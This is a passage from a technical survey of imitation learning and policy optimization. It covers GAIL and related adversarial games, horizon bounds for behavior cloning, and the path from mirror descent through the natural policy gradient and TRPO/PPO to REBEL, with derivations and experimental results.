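$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\big(1-D(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log D(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\pi),$$

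where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy. The entropy weight $\lambda$ was zero in nearly all the experiments. The policy treats $-\log D(s,a)$ as its reward. If the learner takes some action in some state three times as often as the expert, an ideal classifier outputs 0.75 there and the reward is 0.29. If the expert takes it three times as often, the output is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. The learner therefore earns more by shifting toward what the expert does more often.

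To see what the learner is minimizing, let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ visits a pair, rescaled to sum to one. This is its occupancy measure. The ideal classifier is $D=\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$, and substituting it into the objective leaves, up to scale,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,m)-2\log 2,\qquad m=\tfrac12(\rho_\pi+\rho_E).$$

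The two KL terms add up to twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the occupancy measures are equal. When they are equal, the classifier outputs ½ everywhere, and every action gets the same reward of 0.69. Expected reward is linear in $\rho_\pi$, so a learner with the expert's occupancy measure has the same expected reward as the expert under any reward function.

Ho and Ermon arrived at this objective by considering different penalties on the reward player. With no penalty, the solution matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Exact matching is useless with a few hundred recorded state-action pairs in a continuous space, because the recordings assign zero to almost every pair and the learner would have to avoid all of those pairs. A penalty that allows only weighted sums of given features as rewards gives the objectives of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire.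 GAIL's penalty is between these two extremes and adapts to the recordings.

Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect trajectories.
2. Take a gradient step on the classifier so that it separates these trajectories better from the expert's.
3. Take a step on the policy that raises the expected value of $-\log D$. The step uses trust region policy optimization, which limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one.

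Each round, both players make a small update instead of computing a best response, which avoids solving a full reinforcement learning problem between reward updates. But the payoff is not convex in a network's weights, so the theorem that low regret leads to equilibrium does not apply to the procedure used in practice.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained the experts by reinforcement learning on the true reward, which they then hid from the learners. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The scores below are average total rewards.

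| Task (expert's score) | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4,463) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
| Hopper (3,571) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
| Walker (6,717) | 4 | 32 | 4,878 |
| Walker | 11 | 5,947 | 6,850 |
| Walker | 25 | 1,599 | 6,832 |
| Humanoid (9,575) | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
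| Reacher (−4.1) | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

GAIL's advantage is largest where demonstrations are scarce. On Reacher, where a two-joint arm moves to a target, cloning did better than GAIL, and a small entropy bonus narrowed the gap but did not close it at four demonstrations. Versions of the older games with linear reward classes did about as well as GAIL on Hopper but worse than random actions on Ant, a four-legged robot. Individual scores for the larger robots should be read with some caution because they come from one trained policy per dataset size. Cloning's score on Walker, for example, fell from 5,947 with 11 demonstrations to 1,599 with 25, probably because of chance in training.

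GAIL needed few demonstrations but many interactions with the environment. On HalfCheetah it could match the expert from about 200 recorded state-action pairs, but training took 500 rounds of 50,000 simulated steps, or 25 million in total. Humanoid took 75 million. Ho and Ermon note that this amount of interaction is comparable to what their experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

### Three games and their bounds

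GAIL compares the learner's visits with the expert's. Cloning compares actions in the expert's states, and DAgger compares them in the learner's. In their 2021 paper, Swamy and colleagues describe these comparisons as three zero-sum games with different payoffs. They write $T$ for the horizon and assume rewards between −1 and 1. With signs chosen so that the discriminator maximizes, the payoffs per time step are

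$$U_{\text{reward}}(\pi,f)=\frac1T\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

$$U_{\text{off}}(\pi,f)=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\sum_t\Big(f(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(s_t)}f(s_t,a)\Big),$$

$$U_{\text{on}}(\pi,f)=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E(s_t)}f(s_t,a)-f(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

In the reward game, $f$ is a candidate for the unknown reward. The other two payoffs come from the performance difference lemma, which can expand the imitation gap in two ways. The gap is a sum of differences in the learner's action values $Q^\pi$ along the expert's trajectories, or equivalently a sum of differences in the expert's action values $Q^{\pi_E}$ along the learner's trajectories. The learner knows neither function, so the discriminator again picks the worst candidate from a class.

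| Game | Candidate $f$ | Must the learner run in the environment? | Must the expert answer queries? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | reward function | yes | no | GAIL |
| Off-policy value | learner's action value | no | no | cloning |
| On-policy value | expert's action value | yes | yes | DAgger |

Suppose training leaves an error of $\epsilon$, meaning that the discriminator's payoff is at most $\epsilon$ for every candidate function scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The imitation gap then depends on how large the relevant function was before scaling.

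In the reward game, the true reward $r$ is in the adversary's function class, so the gap is $T\,U_{\text{reward}}(\pi,r)\le\epsilon T$. The off-policy game uses $Q^\pi$, which sums rewards to the end of the episode and can be as large as $T$. We must divide $Q^\pi$ by $T$ to fit it in the class, then multiply by $T$ to undo the scaling, so the gap can reach $\epsilon T^2$.

The payoff in the on-policy game compares each action with the expert's average in the same state, so it depends only on the expert's advantages. If no advantage exceeds $H$ in absolute value, rescaling by $H$ gives a gap of at most $\epsilon HT$. Swamy and colleagues call $H$ the recoverability constant. It corresponds to $u$ in DAgger's analysis and is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake, so the bound ranges from order $\epsilon T$ to order $\epsilon T^2$.

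An example shows that the difference between the first two bounds is real. An agent walks along the edge of a cliff for $T=100$ steps. If its first action is wrong, it falls and loses one unit in each of the 100 steps. The expert never falls. Let $\epsilon=0.001$.

A learner that falls in one run out of 1,000 has an expected loss of $0.001\times100=0.1$. In the reward game, the discriminator measures the entire loss because it receives the learner's own runs. This loss averages 0.001 per step over 100 steps, so the learner's error is exactly $\epsilon$ and its gap is $\epsilon T=0.1$.

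In the off-policy game, a learner can fall in one run out of ten and have the same error. The discriminator compares the learner with the expert only at states that the expert visited. They differ by 0.1 at the first of these states and not at all at the other 99, so the average difference is 0.001. When this learner runs, it loses $0.1\times100=10$ units on average, or $\epsilon T^2$.

The two learners score equally in their own games but differ greatly in skill, and an error of 0.001 is correspondingly harder to reach in the reward game. Interaction does not make the cliff less dangerous. If every state has an edge, a learner with an error rate of 0.001 per step still loses about 5 units per run, as in the earlier calculation for cloning, whichever game it trained on. To reduce the loss to 0.1, it could make only about one error in 50,000 steps. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally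 that where recovery is impossible, a fixed rate of wrong actions leads to a quadratic loss even when the learner can query an expert. The practical benefit of interaction is that the problem shows up in the training error.

Their experiments on simulated robots only partly support the theory. AdRIL, their reward-game method, beat GAIL on every robot they tried, and on HalfCheetah it needed far less expert data than cloning. AdVIL, their off-policy method, mostly matched cloning. But cloning also reached the expert's performance once it had enough data, and the quadratic penalty hardly appeared. The researchers inferred that the learner's states differed little from the expert's on these tasks.

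### When cloning avoids the horizon penalty

The bound for cloning assumes a given error per step, without accounting for how that error depends on the number of demonstrations $n$ or the horizon. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes how performance depends on the training data and finds that the penalty for longer horizons often disappears.

They study cloning with log loss, its usual objective. Because the environment's transition probabilities do not depend on the policy, minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing the probability of the entire recorded trajectories. If the policy class $\Pi$ is finite and contains the expert, standard results on maximum likelihood bound the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over trajectories by a quantity of order $\log|\Pi|/n$. This distance measures how little two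 distributions overlap.

For a deterministic expert, the squared distance is at least a quarter of the probability that the learner departs from the expert somewhere in a run. This probability is the same along the learner's runs and along the expert's, because the two are identical up to the first departure. A bound on expert data therefore carries over to the learner's own behavior at no cost. A run without a departure loses nothing, and a run with one loses at most $R$, the range of the total reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

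$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon affects the bound only through $R$ and the size of the class. The bound does not grow with the horizon if the reward is a single unit for success at the end, but it grows linearly if each step can give a reward of up to one unit.

The cliff example is consistent with this result. A learner that falls in one run out of ten has an average error of 0.001 per step and a gap of 10. But 100 demonstrations in which the expert keeps to the path are about 38,000 times as probable under a policy that never falls as under this learner, so a log-loss fit would choose that policy if the class contains it. The data limit the number of departures per run. A longer run spreads the same number over more steps, so $\epsilon$ shrinks like $1/T$ and $\epsilon T^2$ grows only like $T$.

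The result holds only if the policy class $\Pi$ contains the expert and its complexity, $\ln|\Pi|$, does not grow with the horizon $T$. The complexity stays fixed when one network with shared parameters chooses the action at every step, but grows like $T$ when each step has separate parameters. If the expert is stochastic, the gap shrinks more slowly, like $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$. The number of demonstrations that suffices for a fixed gap grows with the horizon as follows.

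| Expert and policy class | Total reward at most 1 | Up to 1 unit per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | no growth | $T$ |
| Deterministic expert, separate parameters | $T$ | $T^2$ |
| Stochastic expert, shared parameters | no growth | $T^2$ |

The quadratic entry for a stochastic expert becomes linear if no single action changes the expected outcome by more than a constant. Log loss also makes the result robust to small optimization errors. If the class contains only deterministic policies, counting mistakes works equally well as long as training reaches zero mistakes, but a small optimization error can then bring back the horizon penalty.

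Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert interactively cannot, in general, remove the remaining dependence. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Recovery takes one step in this problem, but every method, including one that can query the expert, has an expected gap of order $T/n$. For policies with shared parameters, DAgger therefore has no general advantage in how it scales with the horizon. This is relevant to language models, which share parameters across tokens and learn from demonstrations with log loss, although the people who write reference answers are not deterministic experts.

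The remaining case for interaction is mostly that these conditions may not hold. If even the best available policy disagrees with the expert at some rate per step, the error can again grow in proportion to the horizon. One example is a camera-based controller that imitates a planner with access to the simulator's internal state.

Interaction can also make learning simpler. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first move follows a very complex random rule, but an easy second move can correct any first move. A learner with only recordings has to learn the complex rule, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction from a few episodes. In another construction, a learner can identify the expert's policy from very few episodes by deliberately visiting a state that the expert never visits. Foster and colleagues concede that both examples are somewhat contrived.

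GAIL's results are also compatible with the theorem. With four demonstrations, the bound exceeds $R$ even for a class of two policies, so it does not rule out complete failure. Foster and colleagues also point to earlier work in which a learner that can run in the environment but cannot query the expert achieves a better dependence on the horizon.

Their experiments varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps on a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, rescaling rewards to keep the expert's average total constant. Cloning's gap hardly changed on the walker and shrank somewhat on BeamRider, perhaps because longer runs contain more data. A small transformer that learned to close nested brackets did get worse with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, which required a more complex expert network as length increased, and the growth of that network's weights fits their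 explanation. The imitator always had the same architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert. The experiments confirm the theory under its own assumptions but do not show how cloning degrades outside them.

### Restarting from the expert's states

The other main objection to adversarial imitation is that exploration can take a number of trials exponential in the length of the path. In 2023, Swamy and colleagues addressed this by restarting the learner during training in states from the expert's recorded paths, so it does not have to find them. From each of these states, the learner has to choose only the next action. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions per step and a path of $T$ steps, this makes about $|\mathcal{A}|T$ choices, compared with up to $|\mathcal{A}|^T$ complete sequences.

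One version of the method works backwards. It learns a policy for the last step from the expert's final states, holds this policy fixed, learns one for the step before, and continues to the start. Another version trains a single policy and picks the restart time at random. In both cases the number of interactions in each round is of order

$$\frac{T^3|\mathcal{A}|^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal{F}|}{\delta},$$

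where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of reward functions. This is polynomial in the horizon.

Training this way is faster, but the old quadratic bound returns. On the cliff, only one restart in 100 begins at the dangerous first state, so training gives little weight to a mistake there. As before, a learner that falls in one run out of ten has an error of 0.001 and a gap of 10.

Restarts still have an advantage over cloning, because the learner sees what happens after each action. Suppose a walker earns reward in the top two of three rows, and the expert always stays in the middle one. At the second step, the learner's policy wrongly moves down with probability 0.1, and its later policies stay in whatever row they reach. Cloning copies the expert's first action, stays in the middle row, and loses 9.9 units of reward on average over 100 steps. A learner that tries out its own later policies finds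 that it should move up first, and it loses no reward.

The practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes restarts from expert states with ordinary starts. Its bound is the smaller of $\epsilon T^2$, with error measured from expert states, and $\epsilon_{\text{RL}}T$, with error measured from ordinary starts. The researchers could not prove that training on the mixture makes either error small. They tested FILTER on simulated locomotion and on a task where a four-legged robot navigates a large maze, and it outperformed cloning and a strengthened version of GAIL in four of five environments. An even mixture worked best for locomotion, while restarting from expert states every time worked best in the mazes, where exploration is hardest.

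The locomotion tests were deliberately made difficult for cloning. Cloning matched the expert with 25 clean demonstrations, so the researchers made the simulator replace some of the learner's actions with random ones, while the demonstrations contained no such disturbances. Recordings of undisturbed walking do not show how to regain balance, but a learner can learn this by practicing in the disturbed simulator. This is a reasonable model of a robot used outside the laboratory, but it differs from the setting of Foster and colleagues, in which the demonstrations come from the environment where the learner will act.

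Restarting in an arbitrary state is easy in most simulators but usually impossible with a physical robot. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) describes using a cloned policy to first move the robot toward the states where training should begin. How well this works depends on the quality of the cloned policy. On a simulated humanoid, where cloning performed poorly, changing the distribution of restart states had no observable benefit.

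### Hybrid training on expert data

In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) reduce exploration without requiring restarts in the real environment. They observe that imitation does not require a best response. Suppose the discriminator's reward gives the learner's route 0 points, the expert's route 1 point and some unexplored route 2 points. A best-responding learner has to search for the unexplored route, although following the expert would be enough. In the next round the discriminator may move the 2 points elsewhere, and the learner has to search again.

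The argument needs only a policy player that keeps up with the expert on average. Let $f_i$ be the reward function in round $i$ of $N$, $\pi_i$ the policy, and $R^f$ the discriminator's regret. The true reward $r$ is one of the functions that the discriminator could have chosen in every round, so

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi_i,r)\big)\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(J(\pi_E,f_i)-J(\pi_i,f_i)\big)+\frac{R^f}{N}.$$

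The left-hand side is the imitation gap of a policy drawn at random from the $N$ rounds. If the learner nearly matches the expert under the rewards it faced, and the discriminator has no regret, then the gap under the true reward is small. The expert need not be optimal under any $f_i$.

To keep up with the expert efficiently, Ren and colleagues use hybrid reinforcement learning, which trains on a mixture of the learner's experience and the expert's recordings. Their algorithm HyPE fits the action-value function to both, so the learner has examples of good states and actions from the beginning. HyPER also uses both to fit a model of the environment's dynamics, then trains the policy inside that model, where it can freely restart from expert states. HyPE's guarantee of efficiency depends on strong assumptions about the value functions, and HyPER's bound includes the learned model's error multiplied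 by $T^2$.

On locomotion tasks with 64 demonstrations and randomly disturbed actions, both algorithms approached the expert's performance with fewer interactions than FILTER, GAIL-style training and other baselines. The difference was larger on the harder robots. HyPER ran for 150,000 steps in the environment, while the methods without a learned model ran for a million.

In the maze, every older interactive method scored zero, including FILTER. Ren and colleagues explain in a footnote that FILTER's best maze results from 2023 had also relied on hybrid training, which the earlier paper did not mention. Evidently, restarts alone were not enough there, and the expert's actions mattered as well as the states. HyPE did better but still scored below cloning, which it overtook only with restarts in the real environment. HyPER overtook cloning without those restarts, and matched it with about a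 tenth of the interaction that HyPE with restarts needed.

The maze results are a warning to developers about adversarial imitation. Behavioral cloning beat every method that ignored the expert's actions during policy training, even though cloning needed no interaction with the environment. Interaction helped only when the learner used the demonstrations to guide its search as well as to judge the result.

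### A ranking game for demonstrations and preferences

All these games use demonstrations to establish that the expert's behavior should score higher than the learner's. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) treats this comparison as one ranking among many. In each round, the learner produces new behavior, and the dataset gains a ranking that places it no higher than the expert's. The reward player fits a reward function consistent with all the rankings, and the policy player maximizes that reward.

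Besides the rankings that the algorithm generates itself, the dataset can hold preferences collected beforehand, such as a judgment that one imperfect attempt is better than another. The method then learns a single reward function from both demonstrations and comparisons. The game is general-sum because the reward player minimizes a ranking loss, which is not simply the negative of the policy player's reward. The zero-sum argument from low regret to equilibrium therefore does not apply directly. The method instead uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, responds to it. This gives two algorithms, one with the policy as leader and one with the reward function as leader.

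## From mirror descent to natural policy gradient and reward regression (2001–2025)

The games in imitation learning require a policy player with low regret. Hedge has low regret when the options fit in a table, but a neural network computes all its action probabilities from the same weights, so a change that helps in one state also alters the policy in others. GAIL therefore uses a policy update from reinforcement learning, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). TRPO and its successor PPO, long the standard choice for language models, approximate Hedge.

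### A Hedge learner in every state

Suppose a learner knows the advantage $A_t(s,a)$ of every action under its current policy $\pi_t$. Switching entirely to the best-looking action is risky, because the advantages change once the policy does. A more careful learner maximizes its expected advantage minus a price for moving:

$$\pi_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s)=\arg\max_{p}\;\sum_a p(a)\,A_t(s,a)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

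This is a step of online mirror descent with a KL penalty. To solve it, define a candidate distribution and its normalizing constant,

$$q(a)=\frac{\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta A_t(s,a)}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta A_t(s,a)}.$$

Writing the advantage as $\frac1\eta\ln\big(q(a)Z(s)/\pi_t(a\mid s)\big)$ turns the objective into

$$\frac1\eta\Big[\ln Z(s)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big].$$

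Only the KL term depends on $p$, and it is smallest at $p=q$. Each action's new probability is therefore its old probability times an exponential of its advantage, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This is Hedge with advantages as gains. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) states the step in this form, with a temperature in place of $1/\eta$. Adding the same number to every advantage in a state changes only $Z(s)$, so action values work equally well. The raw reward also works when a whole response counts as one action.

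The same step also follows from an objective for the whole policy. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that this objective weights both the gain and the KL penalty at each state by how often the current policy visits that state. The weight cancels, so the policy is updated separately at each state with the same $\eta$.

A separate learner in each state might seem too short-sighted for a task with many steps. The performance difference lemma shows why it is enough. Let $\pi^*$ be any fixed policy, such as the expert, and let $d^*_h$ be the distribution of states it visits at step $h$. Then

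$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big)=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^*_h}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi_t(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{\pi_t}_h(s,a)\Big].$$

The states come from $\pi^*$, which stays the same in every round, so the sum over rounds can move inside the expectation. There it is the regret of the Hedge learner in state $s$. The action values this learner faces keep shifting as the policy changes at later steps, but Hedge's guarantee holds for any sequence of gains. If each step pays between 0 and 1, the average shortfall against $\pi^*$ is at most

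$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln|\mathcal{A}|}{T}}.$$

With 10 steps and 4 actions, the bound falls to 1 unit after about 27,700 rounds. The bound does not depend on the number of states, but each learner needs accurate action values, even in states that $\pi^*$ visits often and the current policy almost never reaches. Restarting from expert states was meant to ease this exploration problem.

The bound still holds if a discriminator picks a new reward function each round, as long as the learner updates its policy using the action values under that function. This update is the small no-regret step that primal imitation methods need.

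### The natural policy gradient

A network cannot take a separate step in every state. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) describes the ideal substitute, which is to take the Hedge step in each state and then find the network whose policy is closest to the result in average KL divergence. If the network cannot represent the result exactly, this projection gives up some of the improvement in one state to fit another, and the regret bound above no longer applies as stated.

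Sham Kakade's natural policy gradient, from 2001, avoids solving the full problem by approximating it near the current weights $\theta_t$. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, performance changes by about $g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is the ordinary policy gradient. The KL divergence is zero at $\delta=0$ and never negative, so it has no first-order term. To second order,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_t+\delta}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_t}\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_{\theta_t}}\big[\nabla\ln\pi_{\theta_t}(a\mid s)\,\nabla\ln\pi_{\theta_t}(a\mid s)^\top\big].$$

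$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It records how strongly each combination of weights affects the action probabilities. Maximizing $g^\top\delta-\frac{1}{2\eta}\delta^\top F\delta$ gives the update

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,F^{\dagger}g,$$

where $F^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse, which stands in for the inverse when some changes to the weights leave the policy untouched.

Replacing $F$ with the identity matrix gives ordinary gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by the change in weights, not in probabilities. Its steps therefore depend on the units of the weights. If a programmer stores $u = w/10$ instead of $w$, an ordinary gradient step changes $w$ by 100 times as much, while a natural gradient step changes it by the same amount as before.

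For a tabular softmax policy, the approximation turns out to be exact. Such a policy stores one number per state and action, called a logit, and makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. In a problem with a single state, action $i$ has probability $p_i$ and advantage $A_i$. The gradient for its logit is $g_i=p_iA_i$, and the Fisher matrix is $F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. Since the advantages average to zero under $p$,

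$$(FA)_i=p_iA_i-p_i\sum_j p_jA_j=p_iA_i=g_i.$$

The natural gradient step therefore adds $\eta A_i$ to each logit, which multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta A_i}$ before rescaling. This is again the Hedge update, and when there are many states, the same calculation applies in each state.

If three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 0, the average reward is 0.5 and the advantages are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. With step size 1, the ordinary gradient multiplies each advantage by its action's probability, so the logits change by only 0.25, −0.15 and −0.10.

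| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Hedge and natural gradient | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The difference is much larger when a good action is rare. Suppose there are two actions, and the one with reward 1 starts with probability 0.001. Hedge multiplies that action's odds by $e$ at each step, so its probability passes 50% after seven steps. The ordinary gradient needs about 500 steps, because its steps shrink with the probability of the good action.

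### Convergence under a fixed reward

When the reward does not change, the update does much better than its regret bound suggests. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, recount that Alekh Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2021 that the natural policy gradient with a softmax policy converges at a rate of $1/T$, independent of the size of the problem. With a finite horizon, a uniform starting policy and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the same line of argument gives

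$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_T)\le\frac1T\left(\frac{H\ln|\mathcal{A}|}{\eta}+\frac{H(H+1)}{2}\right).$$

The first term comes from the initial KL distance to $\pi^*$, and a large step size makes it negligible. The second arises because no update lowers the value of any state, and the total rise cannot exceed the reward available. With 10 steps, 4 actions and $\eta=1$, 69 updates bring the bound down to 1 unit, compared with the 27,700 above. The final policy is also the best so far, so averaging is unnecessary. Both advantages depend on the reward being fixed, so a learner in a game cannot count on them.

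For a language model whose whole response is one action, the calculation is simpler still. Under a fixed reward, $t$ exact steps of size $\eta$ are equivalent to a single step of size $t\eta$:

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{t\eta r(x,y)}.$$

This policy maximizes expected reward minus $\frac{1}{t\eta}$ times its KL divergence from the starting model. Comparing it with the starting model restricted to its optimal responses yields a bound that Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, state as

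$$J^*-J(\pi_t)\le\frac{\ln C}{\eta t}.$$

Here $J^*$ is the highest achievable reward and $C$ is the average number of samples needed from the starting model to get an optimal response. If $C$ is 1,000, $\eta$ is 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall is below 0.1 after 70 steps. If the starting model is instead uniform over all $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, and only one of them is optimal, the same guarantee takes 10,820 steps. The method is therefore feasible for language largely because of the quality of the pretrained model.

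The ordinary gradient can waste that quality. Suppose three responses have probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and rewards 1, 0.9 and 0. One ordinary gradient step of size 1 raises the average reward from 0.64 to 0.70, but the probability of the best response falls from 0.100 to 0.098 because the second response, which is almost as good and much more common, gains more. A natural gradient step of the same size raises the probability of the best response to 0.133.

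Huang and colleagues prove that such losses can accumulate. In their construction, the starting model needs at most six samples on average to produce an optimal response. Even with exact gradients, gradient ascent on expected reward makes that response exponentially rare while the reward keeps rising, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to improve enough. The standard reward-model pipeline uses the same kind of fixed reference, whereas mirror descent measures each step from the latest policy, so it can keep every step small and still move far from the starting model.

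Huang and colleagues' guarantee allows inexact steps if the KL error in each is at most $1/(64\,C\,T^2\ln(eT))$, which is about 0.000008 for $C=6$ and ten steps. They note that practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps before collecting new responses, so current training probably does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. Their complete results, which also count samples and gradient steps, cover only policies that are softmax functions of fixed features.

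### What TRPO and PPO keep

The Fisher matrix of a network with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. In 2015, John Schulman and colleagues published trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which approximates the direction $F^\dagger g$ using products of $F$ with vectors, without forming the matrix. It sets a hard limit on the average KL divergence per update instead of penalizing the divergence. TRPO therefore retains most of the natural gradient. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) adds that if the policy class cannot represent every policy, the natural gradient itself may need modification to stay within the class.

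Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, followed in 2017 and drops the Fisher matrix altogether. Let $w=\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_t(a\mid s)$ be the factor by which an action's probability has changed. PPO runs several rounds of ordinary gradient ascent on

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_t}\Big[\min\big\{w\,A_t(s,a),\;\mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t(s,a)\big\}\Big],$$

where the clip function replaces any value outside the interval with the nearer endpoint. Once an action's probability has moved by the fraction $\epsilon$ in the favorable direction, moving it further brings no gain.

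In the example with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a clip range of $\epsilon=0.2$ means the objective stops increasing once the probabilities reach 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16. The full Hedge step moves them to 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. Because the objective is flat beyond the clipping point, a policy of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 scores the same as 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16. The objective therefore does not correct the policy if a large gradient step, or the effect of other training examples on shared weights, moves it too far.

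Gao and colleagues mainly criticize PPO's clipping, which does not keep the new policy close to the old one and applies the same limit to every action. A KL penalty instead allows a large change in one place in exchange for small changes elsewhere. They also object to the amount of memory PPO uses in practice. With language models, it usually needs the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value network that predicts future reward, each with up to billions of parameters.

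Huang and colleagues find a more limited use for clipping, which PPO introduced as an alternative to the KL penalty. In their analysis, the penalty keeps each step tractable, and clipping supplements it by reducing the number of samples needed when a few responses have very large probability ratios.

### REBEL and regression on reward differences

Gao and colleagues return to the exact mirror descent step and ask a network to fit it directly. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, taking logarithms of the closed form gives

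$$\frac1\eta\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-\frac1\eta\ln Z(x).$$

Everything here is easy to compute except $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. But $Z(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so subtracting the equation for a second response $y'$ removes it. REBEL fits what is left by least squares:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y,y')}\left[\frac1\eta\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\right]^2.$$

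In the three-action example, the Hedge step changes the log-probabilities of the first two actions by 0.38 and −0.62. These changes differ by 1, which equals the difference in rewards, so the loss for this pair is zero. After the ordinary gradient step, the changes differ by only 0.40, and the loss is 0.36.

In each round, the current policy generates $y$, and $y'$ comes either from the same policy or from a fixed source such as a dataset of reference answers. The developer minimizes the loss by ordinary gradient descent, and the result becomes $\pi_t$ for the next round. The method uses no value network, clipping or Fisher matrix.

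If the regression has zero error for every prompt and every pair of responses, REBEL takes the exact mirror descent step and has the same $1/T$ rate, but a finite dataset cannot guarantee zero error. The link to the natural policy gradient relies on a different idealization, that the log-probabilities are linear in the weights near $\theta_t$. A single Gauss–Newton step solves the least-squares problem under this approximation, and that step is a natural gradient step. Huang and colleagues show that the exact minimizer is a natural gradient update, without the approximation, if the policy is a softmax over fixed features, the reward is linear in the same features, and both responses are drawn from the current policy.

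Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee that tolerates error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the regression on the kind of responses it trained on, and let $C_\mu$ be the largest factor by which a target policy's probability for any response exceeds that of the source of $y'$. At least one policy from the $T$ rounds then falls short of the target by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac1T}+\sqrt{C_\mu\,\varepsilon}.$$

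If the target uses some response 1,000 times as often as the source does, the squared error must be around 0.00001 to bring the second term down to 0.1. The guarantee reduces reinforcement learning to regression, but it becomes weak when the target's responses are rare in the training data.

The main experiment trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with rewards from a learned reward model. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones on a sample of 600 posts. The baselines included direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to recorded comparisons without a separate reward model, and RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The figures are win rates in percent.

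| Method | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| DPO repeated on new responses | 47.2 | 63.1 | – |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | – | – | 77.9 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

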